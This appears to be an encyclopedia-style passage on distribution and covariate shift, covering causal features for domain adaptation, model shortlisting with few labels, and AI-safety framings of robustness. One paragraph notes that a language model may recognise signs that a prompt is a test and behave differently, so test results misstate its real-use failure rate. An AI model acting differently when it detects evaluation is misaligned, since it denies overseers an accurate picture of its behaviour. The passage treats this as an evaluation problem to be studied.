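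A shift may have to be strong before ignoring the background improves accuracy. In the example of the blurred photographs of cows and camels, the animal's shape alone gives the right label 80% of the time, so a model that follows the background remains more accurate in any new domain where the background matches the animal more often than that. Using the shape alone is more accurate if the background matches less often, and far more accurate if the association reverses. TableShift and similar collections may contain few shifts of that kind.

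*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. Researchers usually can't tell from the available data which features have a stable relationship with the label, and even when they can, those features may predict it poorly. Nastl and Hardt used a list of five causal features out of 7,491 to predict hospital deaths, and that list probably omits many real causes.

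Kostin and colleagues propose using causal knowledge to shortlist models rather than to pick one. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The causes of the disease are one safe set of features. If a certain symptom is also unaffected by skin tone, adding it would improve the predictions. The researcher trains one model with the symptom and one without it on plentiful data from the first population, then uses a few labelled patients from the new population to choose between them.

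They prove that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for linear regression. Learning a model with d features from the new population alone takes on the order of d/ε labelled cases to come within ε of the best possible error. With a good shortlist and enough old data, it can take on the order of d. Ignoring constants, with 100 features and ε = 0.01, that is 100 cases instead of 10,000. This reduction requires the candidates' errors on the new population to differ enough. If the differences are smaller than roughly log(number of candidates) divided by the number of new labels, no method can reliably choose the best candidate. Larger shifts increase these differences, so causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large.

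Nastl and Hardt also name tasks where causal methods may succeed. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital with a model trained on hospital records. Patients with asthma can appear to be at lower risk in these records because hospitals treat them more intensively, but they lose that protection outside hospital. Another is recognising wild animals in photographs from new places. They argue that the burden of proof is on supporters of causal methods to provide real benchmarks where these methods perform better.

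### Covariate shift in AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, brought the statistical framing into a research agenda for preventing AI accidents. One of the problems it covered was robustness to distributional change. A cleaning robot trained in one kind of building might behave dangerously in another, and a safety check that relies on a trained model could fail there too. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that recognise when conditions differ from training and respond safely. They listed anomaly detection, change detection and transfer learning among the relevant fields.

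For prediction tasks, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes covariate shift with importance weighting as one possible approach, but notes that the variance of the weights is "very large or even infinite" unless the two distributions are close together. As an alternative, it suggests using a well-specified model family. Both positions appear in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), and both assume that P(y|x) stays constant. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead matches specific causes of shift with specific safety problems, so that methods for one can be used for the other.

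Covariate shift is still a useful description of what happens when developers test a language model on prompts that differ from those of real users. Let x be the prompt, including everything the model receives, and y whether the response is acceptable. For a fixed model and a fixed standard, P(y|x) is stable almost by definition, because the chance of an acceptable response to a given prompt does not depend on who wrote it. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of short questions and 2% of long tasks, and long tasks make up 10% of the tests but 40% of real use. Weighting the test results to match real use raises the estimated failure rate from 0.29% to 0.86%.

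Overlap is much harder to achieve. Two long prompts are almost never identical, so a developer has to group them into categories and assume that the failure rate within each category is the same in testing and in use. That assumption fails if test prompts contain signs that they are tests and the model behaves differently because of them. In that case, no weighting of the test results will give the failure rate in real use. This is Ben-David's objection again, since the prompt contains the input that separates training from test.

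Another approach is to examine the model's internal features. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compares ways of using them to predict whether a language model will answer correctly. Features that played a causal role in producing the answer gave the most robust predictions when the prompts changed. Some other features, such as those at the last word or symbol of the prompt, worked only for certain prompts. Unlike density ratios, this method takes into account which features the model relies on.
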